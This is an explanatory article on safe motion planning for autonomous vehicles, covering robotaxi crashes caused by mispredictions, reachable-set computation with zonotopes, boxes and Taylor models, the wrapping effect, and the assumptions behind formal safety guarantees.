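# Safe motion planning for autonomous vehicles under uncertain predictions: reachable sets, set propagation and sampling

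## Uncertain predictions and the idea of a reachable set

Motion planning is the task of choosing a vehicle's position and speed at every moment over the next few seconds. An autonomous vehicle's software has to do this without knowing what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are about to do. Most planners predict the most likely behaviour. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, instead computes every state that another road user could reach under stated assumptions, and the planner keeps clear of all of them. The literature calls the autonomous vehicle the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users.

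### How a wrong prediction becomes a collision

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. Then the bus slowed. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward, inferred that the rear section would move with it, and braked too late to avoid hitting the rear section, which the car could still see. The impact speed was about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt, according to Cruise and the Associated Press article *GM Cruise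 recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023). Cruise changed the software two days after the crash and recalled 300 vehicles.

A robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, made a comparable mistake in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A passenger car was edging out towards its lane. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep coming, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction", which also describes the general problem. It was reasonable to guess that the other car would keep moving, but the plan left no room for that guess to be wrong.

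An autonomous vehicle works in planning cycles. In each cycle it senses its surroundings, predicts how they will change, plans a trajectory and drives the first part of it, then repeats the process with new measurements. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes a prediction method fast enough for 50 cycles a second, while *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) simulates a vehicle that replans between two and three times a second. Each plan extends to a horizon, typically a few seconds ahead.

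Many planners look for a trajectory that avoids the most likely motion of everyone nearby. As Pek, Koschi and Althoff point out in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, such a trajectory is safe only as long as nobody departs from that prediction. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a 20 m gap. The car ahead will most likely hold its speed, in which case the ego vehicle can do the same and the gap stays at 20 m. If the car ahead instead brakes at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle holds its speed, they collide after about 2.2 seconds.

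Replanning can often prevent a collision in a situation like this. If both cars brake equally well, the ego vehicle in the example stops in time as long as it starts braking within one second of the car ahead. But a new planning cycle helps only if it produces a better prediction. Cruise's software presumably repeated its error over several cycles, because it gave more weight to its estimate of the hidden front section than to the slowing of the visible rear section.

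Testing every traffic situation before the vehicle goes on the road is also infeasible. Pek and colleagues estimate that there are 10⁸² or more distinct situations, assuming 20 possible values for each of 63 quantities that describe ten other road users, five lanes and the ego vehicle. Because the number is so large, they check each plan during the drive, just before the vehicle carries it out.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

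Several different things can make a prediction wrong, and they differ a great deal in size.

Measurement error is the smallest source of uncertainty when the sensors work well. Das and Ornik cite mean errors of about 4.7 cm in position, 1° in orientation and 0.1 m/s in speed for high-precision vehicle state estimation. Over three seconds, a speed error of 0.1 m/s shifts the predicted position by 30 cm.

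The other driver's intention matters far more, since three seconds of hard braking or hard acceleration shift a car by tens of metres. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan call the driver's inputs (changing lane, accelerating, braking) the main source of uncertainty about other vehicles. They therefore model those vehicles as point masses. A more elaborate model would need parameters that the ego vehicle cannot measure from outside.

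A simple model can still be wrong. On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix touched a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both contacts to software that may have mispredicted how a vehicle towed in that position would move. A fault in the model is more likely than random sensor noise to cause the same mistake in two cars within minutes. More ordinary model errors are also common. In their simulations Das and Ornik vary the terms of a vehicle model by 10 to 18%, a range they consider consistent with errors reported in studies of real vehicles.

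A planner must also allow for road users that its sensors have not detected. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the ego vehicle is guaranteed to detect every road user, and they assume that someone may enter it from outside at any moment. They therefore place hypothetical "phantom" road users at its edges and predict their motion in the same way as that of detected ones. On four test drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich, their software handled 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms over 29,818 planning cycles, counting each one again in every cycle. Researchers disagree about how pessimistic such assumptions should be. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early approaches that assumed an infinitely long vehicle would emerge from behind an obstruction at maximum speed, and objects that such caution can lead to deadlock in dense traffic. Newer methods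 learn from data how likely each hidden patch of road is to contain a road user.

Finally, the ego vehicle does not follow its own plan exactly. Althoff and Dolan had a converted Cadillac drive the same planned double lane change 27 times, 14 of them over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 on a better surface. The recorded steering angles and turning rates fell into two separate bundles. In an evasive manoeuvre, the deviation can easily exceed a metre. Althoff and Dolan compute it for each manoeuvre, because a fixed margin of that size on all sides would prevent the vehicle from slowly passing through narrow gaps that it would clear.

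### Reachable set, occupancy and the safety test

Reachability analysis handles all of this with sets in place of single values. Let $x$ be the state of a road user, meaning its position, speed and heading. The measured state becomes a set $X_0$ of possible starting states, wide enough to cover the sensor error. The driver's intention becomes a set $U$ of allowed inputs, such as every acceleration up to some limit, and $U$ can also take in disturbances like wind and a rough surface. Write $x(t; x_0, u)$ for the state at time $t$ of a road user that starts at $x_0$ and applies the inputs $u$. The reachable set at time $t$ is then

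$$R(t) = \{\, x(t; x_0, u) \;:\; x_0 \in X_0,\ u(s) \in U \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

The input may change at any moment, so the set covers a driver who brakes for half a second, swerves and then accelerates, along with infinitely many other behaviors. The set shows only whether a state is reachable, not how probable it is.

A road user also has a body. Its occupancy $O(t)$ is the area of road that the body could cover, given all the states in $R(t)$. The ego vehicle has an occupancy as well, which consists of its planned positions, its dimensions and its possible tracking error. A plan with horizon $T$ is safe if

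$$O_{\text{ego}}(t) \cap O_i(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,T] \text{ and every other road user } i.$$

Both occupancies in this test refer to the same moment, so the ego vehicle may drive over a spot that another car could reach two seconds later. The test must also hold at every time $t$, including between sampled instants. A car at 20 m/s covers 5 m in a quarter of a second, more than the length of many cars, so checks that far apart could miss a collision. Koschi and Althoff therefore compute occupancies for whole time intervals.

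In general, nobody can compute the exact reachable set, as Althoff and Dolan note, so practical methods compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the exact one and usually larger than it. Many methods store this set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape that takes little computation to move and add. If the ego vehicle stays clear of the larger set, it also stays clear of the exact one. If it overlaps the larger set, the plan may be dangerous or the set may merely be too big. The planner has to reject the plan either way, which is one reason the method is cautious.

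### A car at 20 m/s

Take a car that travels at 20 m/s and may accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², the default limit that Koschi and Althoff use for vehicles. It may not reverse. Consider only its position along the road. Full acceleration gives the front end of the reachable range and full braking the rear end:

$$s_{\text{front}}(t) = 20t + 4t^2, \qquad s_{\text{rear}}(t) = 20t - 4t^2 \quad \text{until the car stops.}$$

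Two manoeuvres are enough here because braking harder at any moment never puts the car further ahead. Every mixture of braking and accelerating therefore leaves the car between the positions those two manoeuvres reach.

| Time | At constant speed | Rear end | Front end | Length of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 16 m | 24 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 24 m | 56 m | 32 m |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 25 m | 75 m | 50 m |
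| 3 s | 60 m | 25 m | 96 m | 71 m |

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a length of $8t^2$. The range grows with the square of time, so it is four times as long at two seconds as at one. At 2.5 seconds the hardest-braking car stops, 25 m from where it began. After that only the front end of the range moves, so the range at three seconds is 71 m rather than the 72 m given by the formula.

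These figures describe a single point on the car. If that point is the centre of a car 4.5 m long, the occupancy extends another 2.25 m at each end. Measurement error adds only about 0.7 m to the range at three seconds, using the bounds from Das and Ornik's simulations (7 cm in position and 0.1 m/s in speed). Nearly all of the 71 m comes from not knowing what the driver will do.

The ego vehicle is again behind this car, 20 m from its bumper and also travelling at 20 m/s. A plan to hold that speed for three seconds passes a check against the most likely future but fails the set-based test, because the two occupancies touch after about 2.2 seconds. A plan to hold the speed for half a second and then brake fully passes with 10 m to spare, ignoring tracking error. If the planner finds another such plan in the next cycle, the ego vehicle never has to carry out the braking part of this one. The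 test therefore requires the ego vehicle to have a safe response available in case the car ahead brakes, but not to drive as though that car were about to brake.

The example also shows how an over-approximation can shrink. A real car at 20 m/s cannot accelerate at 8 m/s², because its engine lacks the power. Koschi and Althoff let the possible acceleration fall in inverse proportion to speed above 7 m/s. At 20 m/s that leaves 2.8 m/s², and the front end of the range at three seconds drops from 96 m to about 71 m. The range from 25 to 96 m was a valid over-approximation of this smaller range, but larger than necessary. Computing several crude sets, each from a different limit, is often easier than computing one precise set. Their overlap still contains every reachable state, so the rest can be discarded.

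Sideways movement enlarges the reachable set further. If the only limit is 8 m/s² in any direction, then at time $t$ the car is within a disc of radius $4t^2$, which is 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. The disc's area grows with the fourth power of time, until road edges and lane rules limit it. Two extreme manoeuvres are also no longer enough to find the set's boundary. Althoff and Dolan show that different combinations of steering and braking form the boundary at different times. Pek and colleagues warn that the sets can grow to block the whole drivable area over a long horizon, so they apply the test only over a short one.

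The amount of road that remains free and the value of the guarantee both depend heavily on the assumptions. Even the seemingly harmless rule against reversing can fail, because a pickup truck towed facing backwards moves in the direction that the rule excludes.

Researchers take four broad views of what the ego vehicle should allow for. In the worst-case view, which CommonRoad's prediction tool *SPOT* implements, the vehicle allows for every manoeuvre that physics and the traffic rules permit, but stops relying on a rule for any road user who breaks it. In the game view, researchers treat the other road user as an opponent and work out in advance from which states the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision, whatever the opponent does. In the data-driven view, they fit smaller sets to records of how people actually drive, so that the sets contain the true behaviour at a chosen rate. In the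 sampling view, they simulate a finite number of possible futures and look for a plan that does well across them, without claiming to cover every possibility.

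## How a set is propagated through a vehicle model

Set propagation moves the whole set of states forward together, one short time step after another. On a straight road, full braking and full acceleration were enough to find how far a car could get. For a vehicle that steers, or that corrects its course with noisy sensors, nobody knows in advance which combination of errors carries it furthest. The model that Althoff and Dolan use for their Cadillac has seven state variables, six noisy measurements and two disturbances, so trying every combination of extremes would take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 simulations. Even those would miss a disturbance that varies over time and causes resonance.

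### One step of a linear model

The method is simplest for a linear model,

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ determine how fast each of them changes the state. After a step of length $r$ the state is

$$x(r) = e^{Ar}x(0) + \int_0^r e^{A(r-s)}Bu(s)\,ds.$$

The matrix exponential $e^{Ar} = I + Ar + \tfrac{1}{2}(Ar)^2 + \dots$ turns a state into the state a time $r$ later if no input acts. The integral is what the input adds. Since the two simply add up, a program can work out a set for each and combine them afterwards. It multiplies every state in the current set by $e^{Ar}$. It collects in a set $P$ every value that the integral can take while the input varies within its bounds $U$. Then it forms the Minkowski sum, written $\oplus$, which consists of every element of one set plus every element of the other:

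$$R(t_{k+1}) = e^{Ar}R(t_k) \oplus P.$$

An over-approximation of $P$ is sufficient. To compute one, Althoff and Dolan write the first few terms of the exponential series as sets, add them, and bound the sum of the remaining terms.

This gives the reachable set only at separate instants. To cover the time in between, Althoff and Dolan take the convex hull of $R(t_k)$ and $e^{Ar}R(t_k)$, the smallest convex set that contains both. The hull would contain all the input-free motion during the step if states moved in straight lines. Since they usually follow curves, the hull needs an extra margin $E$ for the curvature, and then $P$ again for the inputs:

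$$R([t_k,t_{k+1}]) \subseteq \mathrm{conv}\big(R(t_k) \cup e^{Ar}R(t_k)\big) \oplus E \oplus P.$$

(This form needs a $U$ that is centred on zero. A constant part of the input only shifts the set, and the program handles it separately.)

The margin depends strongly on the step length. When a point moves around a circle of radius 1 m, its path over a 45° step bulges 7.6 cm outside the straight line between its two end positions. Over a 4.5° step, the path bulges less than 1 mm. Making the steps ten times shorter thus cuts the error about a hundredfold, but the program has to take ten times as many.

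### Boxes, zonotopes and support functions

Propagation requires a shape that a computer can store, multiply by a matrix and add to another shape with little computation. The simplest is a box, also called an interval, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. Boxes are efficient, but they cannot represent links between variables. For example, a car that has accelerated hard is both further ahead and faster, but a box around its possible states also includes states in which it is far ahead and slow.

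A zonotope can lean. It has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, called generators:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i g_i \;:\; \beta_i \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

Each generator is a direction in which the state may deviate from the centre, by up to the generator's full length either way. A box is the special case in which every generator lies along an axis. Write $G$ for the matrix whose columns are the generators. The two operations that a time step needs are then

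$$MZ = \langle Mc,\; MG \rangle, \qquad Z_1 \oplus Z_2 = \langle c_1 + c_2,\; [\,G_1 \;\; G_2\,] \rangle.$$

The program maps a zonotope by multiplying its centre and each generator by the matrix. It adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Both operations are exact. The convex hull of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so representing it as one loses some accuracy.

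The car at 20 m/s shows how this works. Let the state be position and speed, so that

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad e^{Ar} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & r \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The measurement errors of 7 cm and 0.1 m/s give the starting zonotope the generators (0.07, 0) and (0, 0.1). In one second, an acceleration within ±8 m/s² changes the position by at most 4 m and the speed by at most 8 m/s. A box around these effects has the generators (4, 0) and (0, 8). With steps of one second, the zonotope develops like this:

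| Time | Centre | Generators | Range of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (0, 20) | (0.07, 0), (0, 0.1) | −0.07 to 0.07 m |
| 1 s | (20, 20) | (0.07, 0), (0.1, 0.1), (4, 0), (0, 8) | 15.83 to 24.17 m |
| 2 s | (40, 20) | (0.07, 0), (0.2, 0.1), (4, 0), (8, 8), (4, 0), (0, 8) | 23.73 to 56.27 m |
| 3 s | (60, 20) | (0.07, 0), (0.3, 0.1), (4, 0), (16, 8), (4, 0), (8, 8), (4, 0), (0, 8) | 23.63 to 96.37 m |

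The generator (16, 8) in the last row began as (0, 8). It represents a car that gained 8 m/s in the first second and has travelled 16 m further as a result. The front end of the set matches the 96 m found from the full-acceleration manoeuvre once 37 cm of measurement error is added. The rear end is more than a metre too far back because a linear model lets the car reverse. The planner can cut that part off afterwards.

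Often a planner needs only the distance that a set extends in one direction, for example towards the edge of a lane. That distance is the set's support function. For a direction $d$,

$$\rho_S(d) = \max_{x \in S} d^\top x, \qquad \text{and for a zonotope} \quad \rho_Z(d) = d^\top c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} |d^\top g_i|.$$

With $d = (1, 0)$ and the generators from the last row of the table, the formula gives 60 + 36.37 = 96.37 m. Support functions also combine easily. The support of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two supports, and the support of $MS$ in direction $d$ is the support of $S$ in direction $M^\top d$. A program that tracks a few directions therefore adds numbers where it would otherwise join lists. (Das and Ornik take this further and compute a set for a single direction only.)

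*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combines both representations and adapts the step length to the unsafe region. The algorithm starts with long steps. If the set for a step crosses into the unsafe region, the algorithm goes back and halves the step, and after several successes it tries a longer one again. Every step length is the smallest one multiplied by a power of two, so the algorithm computes one matrix exponential from scratch and gets the others by repeated squaring. On a model of a building with 48 state variables, it needed 239 steps, compared with 10,000 for a fixed step length. If it fails to prove safety, the same method with the smallest step throughout would have failed too. However, the precision of the result is tailored to one unsafe region, so a planner can't reuse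 the result for a different one.

An outer approximation can overlap the unsafe region even when the system cannot reach that region. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) therefore adds inner approximations, which contain only states that the system can reach. If an inner approximation overlaps the unsafe region, the system can reach an unsafe state.

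### Too many generators, and the wrapping effect

Every Minkowski sum adds generators. The straight-road example gained two per step. Althoff and Dolan use steps of 0.01 s and seven state variables, so adding just one box per step, with seven generators, would leave more than 5,000 generators at the end of a 7.5-second manoeuvre. They cap the order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables, at 200, which allows 1,400 generators.

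To stay under such a cap, the program has to replace the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. The standard method, from Antoine Girard, keeps most of the generators and encloses the rest in a box. The box's half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced generators' components along that axis. Each replacement adds some states that the vehicle cannot reach. The next step carries these forward, and the next replacement adds more. This accumulation, called the wrapping effect, can make the set far larger than the true one.

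Enclosing a rotating set in an upright box after each step can greatly overestimate its size. Rotating a square of side 1 by 45° and enclosing it in the smallest upright square gives a new square of side √2 ≈ 1.41. Repeating this with the new square gives a side of 2. After eight rotations, a full turn, the side is (√2)⁸ = 16 and the area is 256, although the true square is back where it started. A zonotope avoids this growth because the program rotates its two generators and doesn't need a box.

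Shorter steps reduce the curvature error but make the wrapping worse. Enclosing the square after every degree of rotation multiplies its side by 1.017 each time and by about 480 over a full turn. As the steps shrink further, the full-turn factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$.

Extra speed always moves the car on the straight road further forward, so the worst cases are at the corners of the box, and putting a new box around the set at every step does not widen the range of positions. It does widen the range in models whose variables affect one another and change sign, as heading and sideways error do when a car swings back to its path.

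*TERA* (2026), which presents a Python tool for reachability analysis, counts zonotopes as well as boxes among the shapes that suffer from wrapping. For zonotopes the cause is the reduction, as Althoff and Dolan note in *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2011). So it matters how a program reduces them. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, improve this step in CORA, a widely used MATLAB toolbox for set propagation that Althoff introduced in 2015. The alternative to boxing a generator is to absorb it, which means stretching some of the remaining generators until they cover it. *RAZeR* decides between the two for each generator by looking one step ahead. If $M$ is the next step's matrix, boxing a generator $g$ costs

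$$W(M,g) = \big\|\,|M|\,|g|\,\big\|_1 - \big\|Mg\big\|_1,$$

which is the extra half-width, summed over all axes, that the set will have after the next step. For the rotating square, take the generator (0.35, 0.35) that the first rotation produces. Left alone, it becomes (0, 0.5) after the next rotation, with a total half-width of 0.5. Boxed first, it ends up with a total of 1, so the cost is 0.5. The program compares this with the corresponding cost of absorbing the generator and chooses the cheaper option.

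Krsmanović and colleagues tested the method on eleven nonlinear scenarios from earlier papers and from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between reachability tools. It gave tighter sets than the four established methods in almost all scenarios and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on two types of problem, in which the matrix for the coming step was hard to predict. Poor predictions make the sets looser but don't compromise safety, because the sets contain the true one whichever option the program picks.

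### Steering makes the model nonlinear

When a car moves at speed $v$ and heading $\psi$, its lateral position changes at the rate $v \sin\psi$. This rate is nonlinear in $v$ and $\psi$, so the linear method does not apply directly. The usual remedy is to linearize the model near the current state and treat the linearization error as an additional unknown input.

Collect the state and the inputs in one vector $z$ and expand the model around a point $z^*$. For each state variable $i$, Taylor's theorem gives

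$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(z^*) + \nabla f_i(z^*)^\top (z - z^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z - z^*)^\top H_i(\xi)\,(z - z^*),$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\xi$ is some point between $z^*$ and $z$. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. Nobody knows $\xi$, but it lies somewhere in the set of possible states and inputs. Letting it range over the whole set gives a bound on the error.

The bound on the remainder for the sideways drift stays tiny as long as the set is small. For a car heading straight along the road at 20 m/s, give or take 0.1 m/s, the bound is 0.006 m/s if the heading is uncertain by 0.05 rad (about 3°). If the heading is uncertain by 0.5 rad, the bound is 1.25 m/s, about 200 times as large. Linearisation therefore suits a car that follows a path closely far better than one whose driver might do anything.

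There is a circularity here, because the remainder depends on the reachable set and the reachable set depends on the remainder. Althoff and Dolan resolve it by guessing and checking:

1. Guess a set of errors for the coming step. They take the errors from the previous step and enlarge them by a factor of 1.8.
2. Compute the reachable set as if the linearisation error could take any value in the guessed set.
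3. Compute the largest errors that can really occur within that reachable set.
4. If these lie inside the guess, accept the step. If not, stop and report the whole plan as unsafe.

The check is sound because a trajectory could leave the computed set only if its error first exceeded the guess, and step 3 rules that out while the trajectory is still inside. The check stops at the first failure because retries would make the running time unpredictable, and an online check has to finish on schedule. As a result, it may reject a plan that might well pass with a better guess or a smaller set.

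Taylor models, which *TERA* and several other tools use, keep more of the curvature. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval for the remaining error. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives an example with the equation $\dot{x} = x^2$, starting values $z$ between 1 and 1.25, and a step of 0.125 s. The polynomial is $z + z^2t$ and the guessed error is ±0.125. Inserting both into the equation and integrating gives errors between −0.047 and 0.082. This range lies within the guessed one, which proves that the true error stays within ±0.125 throughout the step.

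### Following the faces of a box

Another approach keeps boxes, despite their faults, and propagates them very quickly. It bounds the model with an inclusion function, which takes a box of inputs and returns an interval that contains every possible output. A program can build one by replacing each elementary operation in the model, such as an addition or a sine, with a version that works on intervals. The resulting interval is safe but often wider than necessary. For example, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, bound the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval version returns −0.22 to 0.22, while the true range is −0.18 to 0.22.

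The useful idea is geometric. A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. To find how fast the upper bound of a variable must rise, it is therefore enough to look at the states on the upper face, where that variable is already at its maximum. For each variable $k$, with $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ as the lower and upper corners of the box,

$$\dot{\underline{x}}_k = \text{lower bound of } f_k \text{ on the face } x_k = \underline{x}_k, \qquad \dot{\overline{x}}_k = \text{upper bound of } f_k \text{ on the face } x_k = \overline{x}_k.$$

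These equations form the embedding system, which has twice as many variables as the original model. Simulating it once gives a box that contains every trajectory for every allowed disturbance. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* that this takes about twice as much computation as simulating a single ordinary trajectory.

Using only the rates on the faces of the box matters a great deal for a car under feedback control. Suppose the controller corrects a sideways error $x$ at the rate $\dot{x} = -x$, and the error starts between −1 and 1 m. The fastest rise anywhere in the box is 1 m/s, at the lower bound. If a program moved the upper bound at this rate, treated the lower bound the same way, and recomputed the rates as the box grew, the box would reach ±20 m within three seconds. On the upper face, however, the error is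 falling at 1 m/s, so the face equations shrink the box to ±5 cm in the same time, which is the true range of the error.

The face equations do not eliminate wrapping. With them, the box around the rotating square grows by a factor of 535 per turn, the same factor that re-boxing approaches as its steps get shorter. One remedy is to split the starting box into many small ones and follow each separately, which suits graphics processors because the pieces are independent. The immrax toolbox does this in Python. For a car steered by a neural network, Harapanahalli and colleagues followed 625 pieces in just under 0.1 s.

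Work from 2025 addresses the cause. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) extends the face argument from upright boxes to other shapes, including polytopes whose faces turn along with the linear dynamics. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) works with sets of the form

$$\{\, x : \|\alpha(x - \mathring{x})\| \le y \,\},$$

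called normotopes. The centre $\mathring{x}$ follows an ordinary trajectory, the matrix $\alpha$ sets the shape and tilt, and the number $y$ sets the size. If $\alpha$ turns with the dynamics, $y$ has to grow only for disturbances and for whatever the linear model misses. The rotating square then keeps its size, as it does with a zonotope. The linear bounds that this requires no longer take any manual work, since immrax derives them by automatic differentiation, according to *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026).

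Plain boxes are still used when fast computation matters most. Gould and colleagues apply them to a six-state car model that includes the engine and tyre slip, and they recompute the boxes while the car is racing.

### When the model itself is uncertain

So far $A$ and $B$ were known. For another driver's car they are not. A matrix zonotope describes this kind of uncertainty with the same construction as before, only with matrices in place of vectors:

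$$\mathcal{A} = \Big\{\, A_c + \sum_i \alpha_i G_i \;:\; \alpha_i \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

Each generator matrix $G_i$ represents one source of error and can change several entries together, which is an advantage over giving every entry its own interval. In Das and Ornik's model of a small vehicle, one generator changes by up to 12% how strongly heading and speed affect the motion in both road directions. At a speed of 1.35 m/s and a heading of 18°, two of the affected entries are −0.42 and 1.28. Separate intervals would allow one to be 12% too large while the other was 12% too small, a combination that this source of error cannot produce. Three more generators cover the effect of speed on the turning rate (15%), the response to the accelerator (10%) and the response to steering (18%).

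Multiplying an uncertain matrix by an uncertain state is harder than either problem alone. With one generator each,

$$(A_c + \alpha G)(c + \beta g) = A_c c + \alpha\, Gc + \beta\, A_c g + \alpha\beta\, Gg.$$

The product $\alpha\beta$ also lies between −1 and 1, but it depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Treating it as a third independent coefficient gives a zonotope that contains the exact set but is larger than it. With two matrix generators, a zonotope with $p$ generators becomes one with $3p + 2$, so the number of generators has to be reduced almost immediately.

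CORA can do the whole calculation. Das and Ornik used it to enclose the reachable sets of every model in the family they considered over a 1.65 s horizon, and the computation took 0.457 s. They assume that the unknown matrices stay constant over the horizon, which would not hold if the car drove onto ice halfway through.

### A Cadillac under feedback control

Althoff and Dolan combined these techniques on a real car to compute where the ego vehicle itself could end up while its controller tried to follow a planned path. They used the bicycle model, which merges the front wheels into one and the rear wheels into one, and ignores roll and pitch. Its seven state variables are the position in two directions, the heading, the turning rate, the speed, the front wheel angle, and the slip angle, which is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel.

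The controller compares the measured state with the plan. It steers to correct errors in sideways position, heading and turning rate, and adjusts acceleration to correct errors in speed and distance along the path. Inserting these rules into the vehicle equations gives a closed-loop model whose only unknown inputs are sensor noise and disturbances. The feedback keeps the car close to its planned path, which keeps the set small enough for the linearisation to work.

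The bounds on the unknown inputs have three different origins:

| Quantity | Bound | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measured position, each direction | ±0.06 m | Manufacturer's noise figure, three standard deviations |
| Measured heading | ±0.15° | Manufacturer's noise figure, three standard deviations |
| Measured turning rate | ±0.43°/s | Estimate from sensor data |
| Measured speed | ±0.06 m/s | Estimate from sensor data |
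| Measured front-wheel angle | ±0.02° | Estimate from sensor data |
| Disturbance of the slip angle's rate of change | ±0.2 rad/s | Chosen, to allow for damaged tarmac |
| Disturbance of the turning acceleration | ±0.2 rad/s² | Chosen, to allow for damaged tarmac |

All other disturbances are zero. The starting set includes every state that the sensors recorded at the beginning of the manoeuvre in any test drive, so a single computation covers all the drives. The program then turns each reachable set into an occupancy. It encloses the possible positions in a rectangle along the path, adds the car's length (4.5 m) and width (1.8 m), and widens the result to allow for the uncertain heading. For instance, a heading error of 0.05 rad adds about 22 cm to the width the car takes up.

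The manoeuvre was a double lane change at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) on a former steelworks site in Pittsburgh, with sideways accelerations of up to 2 m/s². For safety, the obstacle that the car had to pass and the two other vehicles were simulated. Both vehicles were in the oncoming lane, and one started level with the ego vehicle. When the other started 110 to 120 m ahead, the occupancies never overlapped and the program verified the plan. When it started 85 to 95 m ahead, they overlapped, so the program rejected the plan and the ego vehicle had to keep to its previously verified one, which ended in a stop behind the obstacle.

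Computing the ego vehicle's reachable set for a 7.5 s manoeuvre took 4.2 s on a laptop, which is 1.79 times as fast as real time. Each other vehicle took only a few hundredths of a second, because Althoff and Dolan compute its occupancy directly from the point-mass model. The check is fast enough only if the planner works well ahead, because at 7.5 m/s the car covers 31 m in 4.2 s. Each new plan must therefore branch off the old one at a point the car will not reach before the check ends. If a child steps into the street, the check would have to finish within about 0.1 s, and the program was too slow for that. For such cases, Althoff and Dolan proposed storing verified emergency manoeuvres in advance.

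The model's simulated heading and position agree very well with those measured on the car. The turning rate and front-wheel angle deviate slightly because the model leaves out the delay of the steering motor, so the added uncertainty has to cover the difference. The comparison includes only gentle drives, which were at constant speed because the researchers had no access to the car's own speed controller.

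In 2011 they had simulated a much harder manoeuvre, in which a car at about 15 m/s swerves around a pedestrian with a sideways acceleration of 0.8 g while braking at 0.2 g, close to the limit of the tyres. Random simulations stayed inside the computed set, which was not much larger than the area they covered. But the simulations used the same bicycle model, so they tested the set computation and not whether a real car behaves that way at the limit, where tyre forces stop growing in proportion to slip and braking shifts weight onto the front wheels.

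### The exact guarantee

For a given plan, the computation proves that the model's state at each moment lies inside the set computed for that moment. This holds for every starting state in the starting set and for every noise and disturbance signal that stays within its bounds, however it varies over time. If the resulting occupancy also stays on the road and clear of the occupancy of all other road users throughout, no collision occurs in the model.

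To apply this to real traffic, Althoff and Dolan assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user and that the models of the ego vehicle and other road users include all relevant real behaviour. They also assume that noise and disturbances stay within their bounds, either always or with a stated probability, and that other road users obey the traffic rules until the ego vehicle detects a violation.

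The assumption that measurement errors stay within their bounds is less secure over a whole manoeuvre than for a single reading. Bounds of three standard deviations cover 99.7% of readings if the noise follows a normal distribution. But a 7.5 s manoeuvre has 750 steps, and if the errors in successive steps were independent, a single sensor would stay within its bounds throughout only about 13% of the time. Real positioning errors change slowly, so the true figure should be higher. One reading slightly outside its bound is unlikely to cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers that drive. The 2011 simulation used four standard deviations, which raises the 13% to about 95% but makes the sets larger.

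The researchers chose the disturbance bounds themselves, so the bounds have no comparable statistical basis. The researchers describe how to build one by driving a great deal, estimating the disturbances, and enlarging the bounds each time an estimate falls outside them, but they left this to later work.

A proof on paper also covers only the algorithm, and the program that implements it can contain errors. Computers round their results, and Harapanahalli and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that immrax did not bound its rounding errors. To test how much such errors matter, Qian and Platzer wrote an independent checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They ran three reachability tools, Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach, on standard benchmark equations and exported the data behind 17 results. The checker confirmed all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and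 JuliaReach.

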